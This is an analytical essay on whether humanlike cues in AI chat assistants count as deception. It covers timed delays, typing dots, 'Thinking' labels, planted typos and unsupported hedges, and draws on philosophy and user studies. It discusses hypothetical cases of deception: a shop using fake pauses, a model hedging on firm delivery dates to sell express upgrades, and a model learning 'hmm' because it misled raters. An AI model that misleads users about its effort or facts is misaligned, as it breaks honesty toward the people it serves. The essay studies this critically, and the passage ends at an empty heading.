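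Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, tested whether people infer unstated meaning from messages they believe an AI sent. They told 40 participants that ChatGPT had sent them one-word messages, each picking out one of three coloured shapes. In a typical round, the message was "red" and two of the shapes were red, a circle and a square. ChatGPT could supposedly have sent "circle" but not "square", so a participant who assumed the sender was cooperative could infer that "red" meant the square. Participants divided 100 points among the shapes, and one who was guessing between the two red shapes would give the square 50.

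Participants who knew the sender was an AI gave the intended shape 60 points on average. In an earlier experiment with the same game, participants gave it 71 points when they believed the sender was an adult and 57 when they believed the sender was a four-year-old. Knowing that the sender was an AI seems to have weakened the implicature without removing it.

When asked afterwards how likely ChatGPT was to be able to do the reasoning, the participants gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may believe an AI *can* choose its words helpfully without assuming that it *does*. They also suggest that some participants may not have seen the reasoning themselves until the researchers explained it. The game was less direct than a chat, since the participants interpreted messages that ChatGPT had supposedly produced beforehand. The shop's assistant answers the customer's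 own question, and reading "i think" as a sign of doubt takes much less reasoning than the puzzle with the shapes.

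## What makes a false impression deceptive

A critic who calls an artificial pause deceptive has to show more than that it caused a false belief. A customer might reasonably but wrongly conclude from the pause that the shop's AI assistant searched the order records. But people also form false beliefs without anyone deceiving them, as when a white wall looks pink at sunset or a friend unknowingly passes on an outdated train time.

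### Lying, misleading and concealing

James Mahon gives the traditional definitions in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). To lie is to tell someone something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false.

Deceiving, unlike lying, therefore doesn't require a statement. Mahon takes an example from Immanuel Kant, in which someone tries to catch a thief by packing a bag as though leaving on holiday. The packer never mentions a journey, but anyone who sees the luggage will infer one. An unmarried person who wears a wedding ring deceives in the same way, and so does a speaker who tells the truth in a fake accent. The shop's planted typo, "chekc", works like the packed bag. It doesn't state that anyone is typing, so it can't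 be a lie about typing, but it can deceive. The same is true of "hmm", because an interjection isn't a statement either.

People can also deceive by telling the truth. In another of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering, or simply misleading. Jennifer Saul (2012) discusses Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship", which was about the present but suggested that there had never been one. For Saul, lying means saying something you believe to be false in a setting where you take yourself to be vouching for its truth. Paltering doesn't require saying anything false, so an "i think" that the order record doesn't support could be a palter.

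Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), argue that lying, unlike other deception, is a breach of faith because the liar gets the victim to trust the liar's word. A customer misled by the typo draws a conclusion from apparent evidence rather than trusting the shop's word, so checking the truth of each of the assistant's statements would not reveal the trick.

Chisholm and Feehan also count it as deception to make someone lose a true belief or to stop them from gaining one, for example by hiding the newspaper page that reports an earthquake. Mahon doubts this, because the victim ends up ignorant, not mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. By this distinction, a shop that says nothing about how its assistant works leaves customers ignorant, while one that shows moving dots as it holds back a finished reply may make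 them falsely believe the reply is still being written.

A lie doesn't have to be believed to count as a lie, but deception requires that someone is actually misled. If the typo fools none of the customers, the shop has only tried to deceive them.

### The argument in five premises

The case against an AI that discloses what it is and still uses humanlike cues has five premises:

1. The cue conveys something to users.
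2. What it conveys is false.
3. Users come to believe it, or act on it.
4. The disclosure does not correct it.
5. Someone intends this effect, or the effect is the reason they keep the cue.

If all five are true of a cue, whoever deploys it deceives users despite the disclosure. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers can find out what a cue conveys by showing people the same message with and without the cue and asking what they infer about the sender. Whether the inference is false depends on what the system did. For example, researchers can check a server log to see whether the assistant queried the order records during the eight seconds.

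Testing what users believe means asking them or watching what they do, such as whether they order elsewhere after reading "i think". *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) supports this focus on belief. It proposes measuring deception by belief misalignment, the gap between what a listener believes and the facts. It reports that this measure matched human judgments of deception better than four earlier ones.

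An experiment to test the disclosure needs four groups, which see both the disclosure and the pause, only the disclosure, only the pause, or neither. If the pause makes people who have read "I'm an AI" more likely to falsely believe that the AI ran a search, the disclosure has not corrected that belief.

Evidence about intention would come from design documents, the model's instructions and product test records. This premise is the hardest to settle because philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intention.

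### Deception without intention

Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers, including Saul and Thomas Carson, would say that Steffi misled Paul but didn't deceive him, because only deceiving requires an intention to cause a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan, however, allow that people can deceive unintentionally.

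Carson keeps the requirement of intention, but in one of his definitions deceivers need not believe that what they convey is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. Someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, and persuades a friend that it is, deceives the friend if the bridge is dangerous. Likewise, a shop that doesn't know whether its assistant searches anything during the wait, but wants customers to think it does, deceives them whenever no search takes place.

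Biologists need a definition that works without intentions. The females of one kind of firefly imitate the mating flashes of another, then eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, discuss how to count this as deception without crediting a firefly with a plan. They begin with an influential account by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, which measures how much a signal changes the probability of some state of the world:

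information = log₂ (probability of the state given the signal ÷ probability of the state)

Suppose 40% of all chat replies follow a search, but 80% of replies that arrive after an eight-second wait do. The wait doubles the probability of a search, so it carries one bit of information (log₂ 2). If a timer caused this wait and no search took place, the wait carries misinformation, because it raises the probability of something that didn't happen. Skyrms counts a misinforming signal as deceptive if signals of its kind systematically benefit the sender and harm the receiver.

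Artiga and Paternotte reject the condition about benefit and harm. White lies can help the people who believe them, and experiments show that some people will tell a lie that hurts them a little if it helps someone else a lot. They also discuss Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking again, it deceived him, whether or not Nikkie lost anything by it.

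Their other objection is that some deception involves no signal in the biologist's sense. Such a signal exists because of its effect on receivers, whose response has evolved to suit it. An insect that looks like a twig succeeds by provoking no such response. *Deception as Mimicry*, which develops the theory further, argues that models built on signalling have tended to lead people to the wrong definitions. This matters for typos because they are not signals in the biologist's sense either.

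Artiga and Paternotte define deception by function instead of benefit and harm. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Something is deceptive, on this definition, if its function is to misinform someone or keep information from them, and it does so. Natural selection can give a thing its function, and so can a designer's intention. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator is making an error rather than deceiving, since such calls exist because they usually inform.

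*Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), a short book, began as a defence of the idea that deception is a kind of manipulation. According to the preface, its author switched to the functional view partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's paper.

### One pause, two verdicts

Suppose the shop tests its assistant with instant replies and with an eight-second delay. Customers ask for a human less often with the delay, so the shop keeps it. The assistant isn't searching for anything during those seconds, and nobody at the shop has thought about how customers interpret the delay.

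By the traditional definition, the shop does not deceive anyone, because nobody there intended a false belief. At most, the wait misleads.

By Artiga and Paternotte's definition, whether the wait is deceptive depends on why it worked. If customers accepted the answer because they thought the assistant had looked up their order, the wait exists because it misinforms, and it is deceptive. If they instead liked having time to read the previous message, any belief in a search is a side effect, like the noise of the heart. The shop could find out by telling some customers that a timer adds the wait. If they still ask for a human less often, the false belief probably didn't cause the difference.

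Skyrms's account would also require the wait to leave customers worse off. If the parcel does ship on Friday, each customer may have lost only eight seconds.

Under both the traditional and functional definitions, a pause is deceptive if a manager orders it so that customers will think the assistant is checking, but not if the assistant is really searching. The definitions differ when a company chooses a cue because it gets good results, without asking why. The functional definition seems better here, because otherwise a company could avoid deceiving anyone by not looking into why its tests come out as they do. However, it also means that a company can deceive its customers without any employee knowing, so "deceptive" no longer implies that somebody is to blame.

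### Definitions for AI systems

The program itself may not be able to deceive in the traditional sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that traditional accounts require a deceiver to have intentions, and a liar to have beliefs and the ability to make assertions as well. It is unsettled whether language models have any of these, so *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from research on animals.

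Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition for AI agents in 2023. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates its three conditions. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe that it is true.

"Intentionally" has a technical meaning here, which *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates with a game. A player, usually strong but occasionally weak, chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. The player does best by always defending, because the opponent then can't tell when it is weak. But if the opponent were certain not to attack, the player would switch to the honest strategy of retreating when weak, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. This test of intention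 needs only the player's choices, so it can apply to software.

We can also ask whether the shop would still make customers wait if they were certain to accept the assistant's answers anyway. If it wouldn't, it uses the wait to get them to accept the answers. Ward and colleagues require the shop to intend to influence the customer's decision, but not to intend the false belief. The shop that kept the wait after a test therefore meets the first condition. If its customers believe the assistant is searching and the shop doesn't, it meets the other two as well, so this is deception under the definition even though nobody intended a false belief. As restated, the conditions don't require the belief to influence the decision. They would therefore also cover customers who believed the assistant was searching but accepted the answer for some other reason, which seems too broad.

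The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines deception by its benefit to the sender and doesn't require intention. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the sender's and acts reasonably on it in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the sender. The survey contrasts this with hallucination, where a model produces false content but gains nothing from the reader's response. It is easy to see what a shop gains if customers trust its assistant's answers, but much harder to say what the model gains from a typo.

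Other researchers judge deception by what the system represents internally. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that a deceptive agent must mislead others while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. By this standard, an assistant that writes "i think" about the Friday date would be deceptive only if it also represented the date as firm.

Even this kind of mismatch may not show that the model aims to mislead. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces a trade and a cover-up, though nothing in it aims to affect anyone's beliefs.

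Shkolnikov therefore suggests checking whether a model prefers falsehoods specifically when they benefit it. For example, a trading program can protect its gains by falsely denying an illegal trade, but it gains nothing by falsely confessing to one. In experiments on two families of models, some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism that would explain it as deception. Other tests showed that a model's preference for misleading answers could depend on what the recipient knew.

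We could check the assistant's hedges in a similar way. Suppose the shop sells express delivery, so it sometimes profits when a customer doubts the Friday delivery date. If the model hedges just as often when doubt brings in no money, it is more like the coins. If it hedged on firm dates only when doubt could sell an upgrade, that would suggest it hedges *because* this misleads. Shkolnikov would still want to know whether the model came up with the strategy itself or got it from its training or instructions.

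### Designer, operator and model

A software company may build the timer, the shop may switch it on, and the language model may write "hmm" though neither asked for it. The premise about intention can be true of one of the three and not the others.

If a designer builds a setting that adds typos so that customers will imagine someone typing, the designer has the intention that the traditional definition requires. The shop that operates the AI may not know that the setting is there. If the shop finds out and still leaves it on, Chisholm and Feehan would call this deception by omission, which includes knowingly allowing someone to acquire a false belief.

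A program that imitates human typing can be much less sophisticated than the plan behind it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a scale from animal research that runs from passive deception, such as camouflage, through conditioned deception to tactical deception, as in primates and crows. A script that swaps two letters in every tenth message is about as sophisticated as camouflage, even if the company that wrote it is practicing tactical deception.

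A model may pick up typos or hedges from human writing without anyone having planned it. The habit exists because it fitted the training text, not because it misled anyone. By Artiga and Paternotte's definition, a reader who concludes that a person is typing has made an error but has not been deceived.

But companies usually go on to train their models on people's ratings of the answers. Suppose raters preferred answers containing "hmm" because they took the word as a sign of careful thought, even though the model had produced those answers in the same way as the others. The model would then write "hmm" partly because the word had misled raters, and the habit would have a deceptive function that nobody chose. To tell whether this has happened, researchers would need to know why raters preferred those answers, which the ratings alone don't show.

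### Danaher's three kinds of robot deception

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), also avoids making deception depend on the machine's intentions, since whether robots have intentions is one of the things they might deceive people about. In his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves some ulterior end of the robot or a third party. He writes about robots with bodies, but the definition also fits a chat. He divides robot deception into three kinds:

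- **External state deception** is about the world outside the robot. A medical robot might give patients a false impression of their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as an emotion.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have. A robot might turn its eyes away while a hidden camera goes on recording.

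Danaher thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception. He argues from ethical behaviourism, the view that behaviour is enough to justify our beliefs about how to treat others. Nobody can observe another mind directly. Danaher knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can judge only by what he does. He argues that facts about biology or brains shouldn't override evidence from behaviour. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue, yet we don't treat their feelings as fake. So, on his view, if a robot consistently behaves as if it cares, people are justified in treating the care as real.

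Some surface signs are poor evidence of what a robot can do. Danaher writes that painted eyes are no reason to believe that a robot can see, and that people should check whether it can describe what is in front of it. A robot's signals may give a false impression if they are incomplete or contradict one another.

Critics reply that the missing inner state is the problem. The sociologist Sherry Turkle writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling", and that relationships built on it are illusions. Language models learn from text in which people write "hmm" and "happy to help", so they would produce such phrases whether or not they had anything like the corresponding states. This makes their consistent behaviour weaker evidence of feeling.

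Researchers also disagree about what people's responses to humanlike cues imply. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger warn that the response is automatic, which makes people easier to manipulate. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argue that if the response is automatic, it doesn't depend on a false belief and so needn't involve deception. If they are right about a friendly "hmm", the premise that users come to believe something false doesn't hold for that cue, even if people respond warmly to it. But a customer who turns down express delivery because the assistant seems to have checked the date is acting on a belief.

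Even if Danaher is right about feelings, his leniency covers little of what happens in the shop's chat. It covers the impression that the assistant cares, because there is no direct way to check for care. It doesn't cover typing and searching, since the shop can establish whether they took place. The eight-second wait may belong to two of his categories, because it suggests a search that didn't happen and hides the assistant's ability to answer immediately. If the record leaves no doubt about Friday, the hedge gives a false impression of the order itself, which makes it external state deception. Danaher would judge that as he would judge the same behaviour in a shop worker.

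Danaher is strictest about hidden states. If a robot friend or carer hides its abilities in a way that harms its user's interests, he calls this betrayal, because the user has come to rely on its loyalty. A single purchase creates few duties beyond the ordinary rules of trade. By this reasoning, a timer that imitates human reply times could be a minor matter in a shop's chat but more serious in a companionship app.

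Danaher also recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano loves Roxane but writes the letters another man uses to court her. In the shop's chat, the assistant writes "hmm" and the shop benefits if the customer finds it reassuring. The customer learns from "I'm an AI" what is writing the messages, but not why it writes them that way.

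## Delays and typing indicators

Whether the eight-second wait in the shop's chat misleads anyone depends first on what causes it. The assistant may need some of the time to search the order records and generate a reply. The shop may have added the rest, either as a fixed amount or in proportion to the length or complexity of the message. What the customer sees during the wait is a separate choice. A designer can show the same moving dots, or the word "Thinking", whether the assistant is still searching or has already finished its answer.

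### What fills the wait

A system takes longer to reply when it has more work to do. Searching a database takes longer than answering a greeting, and a language model takes longer to produce a long answer than a short one because it generates text piece by piece. An unaltered delay therefore gives some information about the work behind the reply, though not much, because a busy server or a slow connection also causes delays.

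A fixed rule removes most of this information. Suppose the shop holds every reply until eight seconds have passed. A reply that took a three-second search then arrives after the same wait as a greeting that was ready in half a second. But a customer who notices that every reply takes eight seconds has good reason to suspect a timer.

A delay that grows with the length of the message is harder to spot, because a person would also take longer to type a longer message. Gnewuch and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that added 50 milliseconds per character. At that rate, "hmm i think it ships friday" would take 1.35 seconds. At the 0.3 seconds per character that Jones and Bergen used in their Turing tests, it would take about eight seconds.

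In the 2022 experiment with the phone-plan chatbot, there was no measurable difference in how participants perceived the chatbot whether its delay was constant or imitated a typist by following the complexity of its text. But each version had only about 67 participants, and people have little chance to notice a pattern in one short conversation.

### Two, nine and twenty seconds

*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested waits closer to those of current language models. The 240 participants were US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. They all knew they were working with an AI assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan. The others did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist.

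Each person did three tasks and waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first words of every reply. The software sent the request to GPT-4o immediately, held the answer until the assigned time had passed, and then displayed it at a steady pace. During the wait, participants saw only a pulsing cursor. The researchers left out any "thinking" label to test the effect of time alone.

GPT-4o did no extra work for the people who waited longer, so anyone who believed it had thought harder during a 20-second wait was wrong.

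After the tasks, participants rated the assistant on seven statements, each on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was that its responses "were thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account". The researchers also asked whether participants had noticed a delay.

| Wait for the first words | Average thoughtfulness | Noticed a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 27% |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66% |
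| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 82% |

Usefulness ratings were highest with a nine-second wait, averaging 6.44 compared with 6.19 at two seconds. Ratings at 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The length of the wait had no reliable effect on trust, or on how clear, relevant or well informed about the task people found the answers. People also sent about as many prompts and copied about as much text whether they waited two seconds or 20.

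The effects that did appear were small. Answers that took nine seconds scored a third of a point higher on thoughtfulness than answers that took two seconds, or about 0.3 of a standard deviation, and even the faster answers scored close to 6 ("agree"). Leaving aside differences due to the task, the wait accounted for about 4% of the variation in thoughtfulness and 3% in usefulness. On the same measure, the type of task accounted for 13% of the variation in usefulness.

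The result for usefulness is also less certain. If the wait made no difference, a result this strong would still occur by chance about three times in 100, and the researchers tested seven ratings, which made a chance finding more likely. They also dropped 63 people whose typical wait ran more than 20% over its target. Overruns of that size are most likely when the target is two seconds, so the people left in the fast group may have had better connections than the other participants.

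### How people explained the wait

The written comments show more directly what participants believed. Of the 140 people who had noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, when in fact the software was holding the text back. One person in the 20-second group assumed the AI needed the time because it "was providing quite a bit of information".

Another 63 people wrote that the delay made little or no difference to them. About one in seven suspected a technical problem, including one who wondered whether the internet connection had failed. That belief was also false, though it didn't make the assistant look better. Both groups were trying to explain the wait, and nothing on the screen indicated that a timer had caused it.

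The number 43 can't show how many of all 240 participants thought the AI had spent the time deliberating. The question mentioned thoughtfulness as an example of what a delay might affect, which may have suggested the idea to some people, and the researchers asked only those who had noticed a delay. But the answers do show that people who know they are using an AI can come to believe it spent a delay deliberating.

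It is less clear whether this belief raised the ratings. Tan and colleagues favour the explanation that people infer quality from apparent effort, but they do not report whether the 43 people who inferred deliberation gave higher ratings than the others. A pause also gives people time to reread the task, which might make the answer seem better when it arrives. This probably doesn't explain much, because only five people, all in the nine-second group, described using the wait productively.

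In NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, an article about the experiment, Tan says that a short pause can make "the same response feel more thoughtful and useful". However, participants wrote their own prompts and received different responses from the same model. The researchers assigned the waits at random, so large differences in response quality between the groups are unlikely, but no participant rated the same response at two speeds.

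### Expectation

Earlier experiments with chatbots produced conflicting results. In *Faster Is Not Always Better* (2018), Gnewuch and colleagues delayed each reply according to the complexity of the reply and of the message before it. The delays made the chatbot seem more human and left people more satisfied with the conversation. Other researchers found that people liked a delayed chatbot less than one that answered instantly, or judged its personality more negatively.

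*The Chatbot is typing* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2018) compared two typing indicator designs in an online experiment. In the preliminary results, graphical indicators increased social presence, but only among people who were new to chatbots.

Gnewuch and colleagues ran the 2022 experiment, with 202 participants, to try to explain such conflicts. The delay raised social presence among newcomers but lowered it among experienced users. They explain this difference with expectancy violations theory, which came from research on how people behave towards each other. When someone does something unexpected, such as standing too close, we notice it, look for a reason and judge the person accordingly.

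People who have only chatted with other people expect to wait for a reply. When a chatbot answers instantly, they start thinking about what kind of partner they are dealing with, which interrupts their automatic social response. People who are used to chatbots expect instant replies, so a delay surprises them. The same reasoning could explain why typing indicators worked only for people new to chatbots, who knew the indicators from chats with people.

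The pattern of scores fits this account fairly well. With delayed replies, newcomers and experienced users felt almost the same social presence. They differed mainly over instant replies, which newcomers found much less personal. However, the researchers asked participants whether they had used chatbots, not how quickly they expected a reply. Experienced users may also have differed from newcomers in other ways, such as their interest in technology.

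The benefit to a company looks slight. On a seven-point scale, newcomers' average intention to use the chatbot again was 4.20 with instant replies and 4.34 with delayed ones. For experienced users, the averages were 4.66 and 4.58. Despite these small differences, the researchers did find an indirect effect in their statistical model, in which the delay changes the intention to use the chatbot by changing social presence.

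The experiment by Tan and colleagues and the 2022 experiment tested very different waits, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The participants in the Tan experiment all used AI regularly and still rated slower answers more highly. In 2022, the slow chatbot took 2.3 seconds on average, and people still gave its speed 5.81 out of 7, where 7 meant fast. Four years later, Tan and colleagues used two seconds as the fast condition. People used to waiting for a language model are unlikely to be surprised by a pause of several seconds before a piece of writing.

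The questions differed too. A person can find a nine-second wait impersonal and still think it produced a better answer. People's expectations help explain when a delay feels out of place, but not why they would credit a slower answer with more thought.

### The labour illusion

When people can't easily judge the quality of something, they often go by how much effort it seems to have taken. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton described a version of this in 2011, which they called the labour illusion, in which people can prefer a website that takes longer but appears to be working for them over one that gives the same results at once. Gnewuch and colleagues cite this work as evidence that delays can help a website by signalling the effort behind its product recommendations.

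When people do the work, the time they spend is a reasonable rough guide to its quality. If one colleague spends an hour on a report and another spends a minute, the first report is usually better, because effort takes time and tends to improve the result. When a timer sets the delay, the length of the wait no longer depends on effort, so it isn't evidence of quality either.

The illusion can therefore involve two false beliefs, that the system was working during the wait and that the work improved the answer. A travel website that really searches 50 airlines while the customer watches creates no false belief about its effort. But the customer may still overvalue the result if the first airline it checked had the cheapest ticket.

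Tan and colleagues also cite research on AI image generators in which users often took a longer wait to mean that the AI was "thinking harder". Some rated the images more highly after a longer wait. The content was identical, so this research addresses the weakness in Tan and colleagues' own study.

### Telling users why they are waiting

A company could explain the timing of its replies so that users don't have to guess. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) had ten people evaluate five designs for such explanations, then tested the highest-rated one online with 194 participants. Some participants received instant replies, while others waited longer for longer answers.

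The explanation made the instant chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy, but it had no effect on either score when the replies were delayed. Tan and colleagues describe the same experiment as evidence that a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increases trust, which is nearly the opposite of the result.

One possible reason is that a delay proportional to the answer already seemed natural, while an instant answer made people wonder about the timing. But a rise in trust doesn't show that people understood the timing. A false explanation could increase trust just as much, so researchers would also have to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was doing.

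The explanation also has to give the real cause of the delay. "We add a short pause so that you have time to read" would accurately explain a delay set by a timer, but "Checking your order" would be false if the check had already finished. Either message makes the wait less puzzling, but only the true one would correct a customer's belief that the assistant is still working.

Tan and colleagues consider whether some of these pauses might count as benevolent deception, meaning deception intended to help the user. They argue that a delay caused by real computation needs little justification, but that when designers pace replies to influence how people interpret them, users should be able to find out about the pacing or control it. NYU Tandon also asks whether companies should tell users about this kind of pacing.

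But the paper also suggests that developers of writing and research tools might slow down replies on purpose, because quick answers can seem shallow. A developer who adds seven seconds for this reason wants the same text to seem deeper. If the developer expects the delay to work by making users think the model deliberated for longer, then the developer intends to cause a false belief, as the traditional definition of deception requires.

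Telling users about the timer would remove that objection, but it might also remove the benefit if the higher ratings depend on users believing the effort is real. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report testing this.

### The source of "performative deliberation"

Tan and colleagues use the term "performative deliberation" for hesitation, slow pacing and gradually revealed text that imitate thought, so that users credit a system with more reasoning or competence than it has. They attribute the idea to *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a study of dark patterns in language models. A dark pattern is a design, such as a hidden button for refusing an offer, that misleads or pressures people into doing something they might not otherwise do.

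Neither the term nor a category for misleading pauses appears in that paper. Shi and colleagues sort manipulative behaviour into five categories with eleven subcategories, and two of these come close:

- **Opaque Reasoning Processes** covers answers that look confident and coherent but rest on hidden, flawed or invented reasoning. In the example that participants saw, an assistant supplied a list of academic references, and some people suspected that it had made them up.
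- **Interaction Padding** covers needlessly long answers and too many follow-up questions. It does waste the user's time, but it does so with extra words.

So "performative deliberation" is best treated as Tan and colleagues' own description, without the support that the published categories have. Shi and colleagues drew their categories from earlier research and refined them using 482 reported incidents involving chatbots and language models. Artificial pauses did not emerge as a separate category. They may be rare in such reports because they do little harm, or because users who can't tell a programmed delay from a real search don't know there is anything to report.

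People also miss manipulation even when they can see all of it. When Shi and colleagues showed 34 participants a padded answer next to a plain one and asked whether anything seemed manipulative, 19 identified the padding, while some of the others took it for thoroughness. A pause gives the customer even less to examine, because there is no undelayed reply to compare it with.

The paper's general definition could still apply to an artificial delay. It covers manipulative or deceptive strategies that steer users towards beliefs they might not otherwise adopt, whether or not anyone designed them for that purpose. A timer that makes people believe an AI deliberated for 20 seconds fits that definition. Like the functional definition of deception, it would also cover the timer if a company kept it without asking why it worked.

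### Dots, timers and "thinking" labels

Typing indicators could also make people believe that something is typing. None of these experiments asked participants whether they believed this. There is better evidence that people believe the system is making an effort, and whether they are right depends on what the system is doing while the indicator is displayed.

| What the user sees | What the system is doing | Is the apparent effort real? |
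|---|---|---|
| Moving dots | Searching or generating a reply | Yes |
| Moving dots | Holding back a finished reply | No |
| "Thinking" | Working through intermediate steps | Yes |
| "Thinking" | Holding back a finished reply | No |

Typing dots that appear while a model computes give a broadly accurate impression. They indicate that a reply is coming and that the connection still works, which is useful during a long wait. But a customer who thinks the search is more careful when the dots last longer could be wrong, because the server may just have been busy.

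Showing typing dots when a reply is already finished misleads customers about the effort behind it, and telling them "I'm an AI" does little to correct that. In 2018, customers who knew they were using a chatbot had some reason to suspect that a delay was artificial, since chatbots usually answered at once. Many AI systems now take several seconds or longer to reply, so a customer who reads the disclosure has good reason to believe the dots are real.

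A reasoning model is a language model that generates intermediate steps before it answers. When such a model displays "Thinking", the label describes real additional computation. The label doesn't show whether the model thinks the way a person does, but for somebody deciding how much to rely on the answer, it matters more that the extra computation took place.

Some products also show the intermediate steps. Users can check these for mistakes or for important facts the model missed, which a label doesn't let them do. The displayed steps may still leave out things that influenced the answer.

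Real effort can still mislead people about quality. Tan and colleagues point out that a long wait may raise expectations too far, particularly for advice, where more thinking time doesn't necessarily lead to a better answer. A display reading "Thought for 20 seconds" can accurately describe what the system did and still persuade someone to trust a poor recommendation. A company that knows its longer waits don't improve its answers shouldn't present them as a sign of quality.

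During an artificial delay, a "Thinking" label is worse than typing dots in one respect, because it puts into words what the dots only suggest, that work is going on. A developer who displays "Checking your order" knowing that the answer is finished is making a false statement, which is close to an ordinary lie. "Thinking" is slightly more ambiguous, because some users may read it as "please wait".

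Many waits will combine real processing time with added delay. If the shop's assistant searches for three seconds and a timer adds five, the customer is right that it looked up the order but overestimates how long that took, which is probably harmless. If the assistant never opened the record, the same eight-second wait could lead the customer to rely on a check that didn't happen.

No experiment described here shows how often people would act on that mistake. The finding that longer waits did not increase trust is reassuring, but participants had no money or deadlines at stake. The researchers also did not test whether people accept wrong answers more readily after a longer wait. A better test would be to give participants some wrong delivery dates, vary the wait, and count how many check the order themselves.

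## Typos, corrections and lowercase

After the eight seconds, the shop's customer reads "let me chekc", then "*check", then a line without capitals. A company could produce all three by telling its assistant to sound casual, but a typo implies something about the writer that lowercase doesn't.

### A slip and a style

A language model can write in lowercase as genuinely as a teenager can, because lowercase is a style that any writer can choose. A typo such as "chekc" is an unintended slip, and because a chatbot can't press a wrong key, it can at most imitate that slip.

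Suppose a bank prints its letters in a typeface that looks like handwriting. A reader who knows the letter was printed can still find it friendly. But an ink smudge printed beside the signature adds something only if the reader thinks a pen made it.

This difference has some moral weight. The shop's lowercase can work without misleading anyone, but a designer who plants a typo wants the customer to be wrong about where it came from, which is close to the intention that the traditional definition of deception requires.

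A deliberate typo does little harm if it only makes the customer imagine the assistant using a keyboard, but it is more serious if it also changes how attentive or reliable the assistant seems.

### Typos left uncorrected

Programmers planted typos in their Loebner Prize entries, expecting mistakes to make the programs seem human. Two experiments with uncorrected typos found the opposite. In *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot* (Westerman, Cross and Lindmark, 2018), participants asked prepared questions of a "chatbot" that a researcher was running, and typos in the answers made the respondent seem less human.

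*Is Making Mistakes Human?* (Bührke, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the shop's case, because one of its chatbots introduced itself as Laura and added "I'm not a human being". That chatbot also used emoticons, showed blinking dots and took longer to send longer replies. A plainer chatbot did none of this and gave short prompts such as "Enter the date:".

The researchers then made a version of each chatbot that made typos, such as "Heloo" for "Hello" and "dat" for "date", and never corrected them. Each of the 228 participants used one of the four versions to make a trial booking for an electric bike.

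| Chatbot | Typos | Perceived humanness | Social presence | Service quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 4.33 | 1.63 | 4.25 |
| Plain | Yes | 3.85 | 1.80 | 4.04 |
| Laura | No | 6.50 | 3.76 | 5.41 |
| Laura | Yes | 5.76 | 3.13 | 5.02 |

Typos lowered the humanness score of Laura, the chatbot with a name, emoticons and pauses, by about half a standard deviation. The drop in service quality could be due to chance, as could all the differences between the plain chatbot with typos and the one without. Even with typos, Laura scored well above the plain chatbot without them, so those three features together mattered more than the spelling.

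The humanness score in this experiment partly measures competence. Participants rated whether the chatbot seemed human-like, but also whether it seemed competent, conscientious and committed to their questions. A misspelled greeting can therefore lower the score by making the chatbot seem careless, without making it seem more like a machine.

Some participants called the typos a sign of unprofessionalism, and one wrote that "the chatbot is not ready for society until the developer corrects the mistakes". They knew they were using software, so they blamed its developers. They were wrong about the cause, because the researchers had added the typos deliberately to imitate human typing errors. But believing that the developers were careless is more likely to hurt the company than the customer.

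### Typos that the agent corrects

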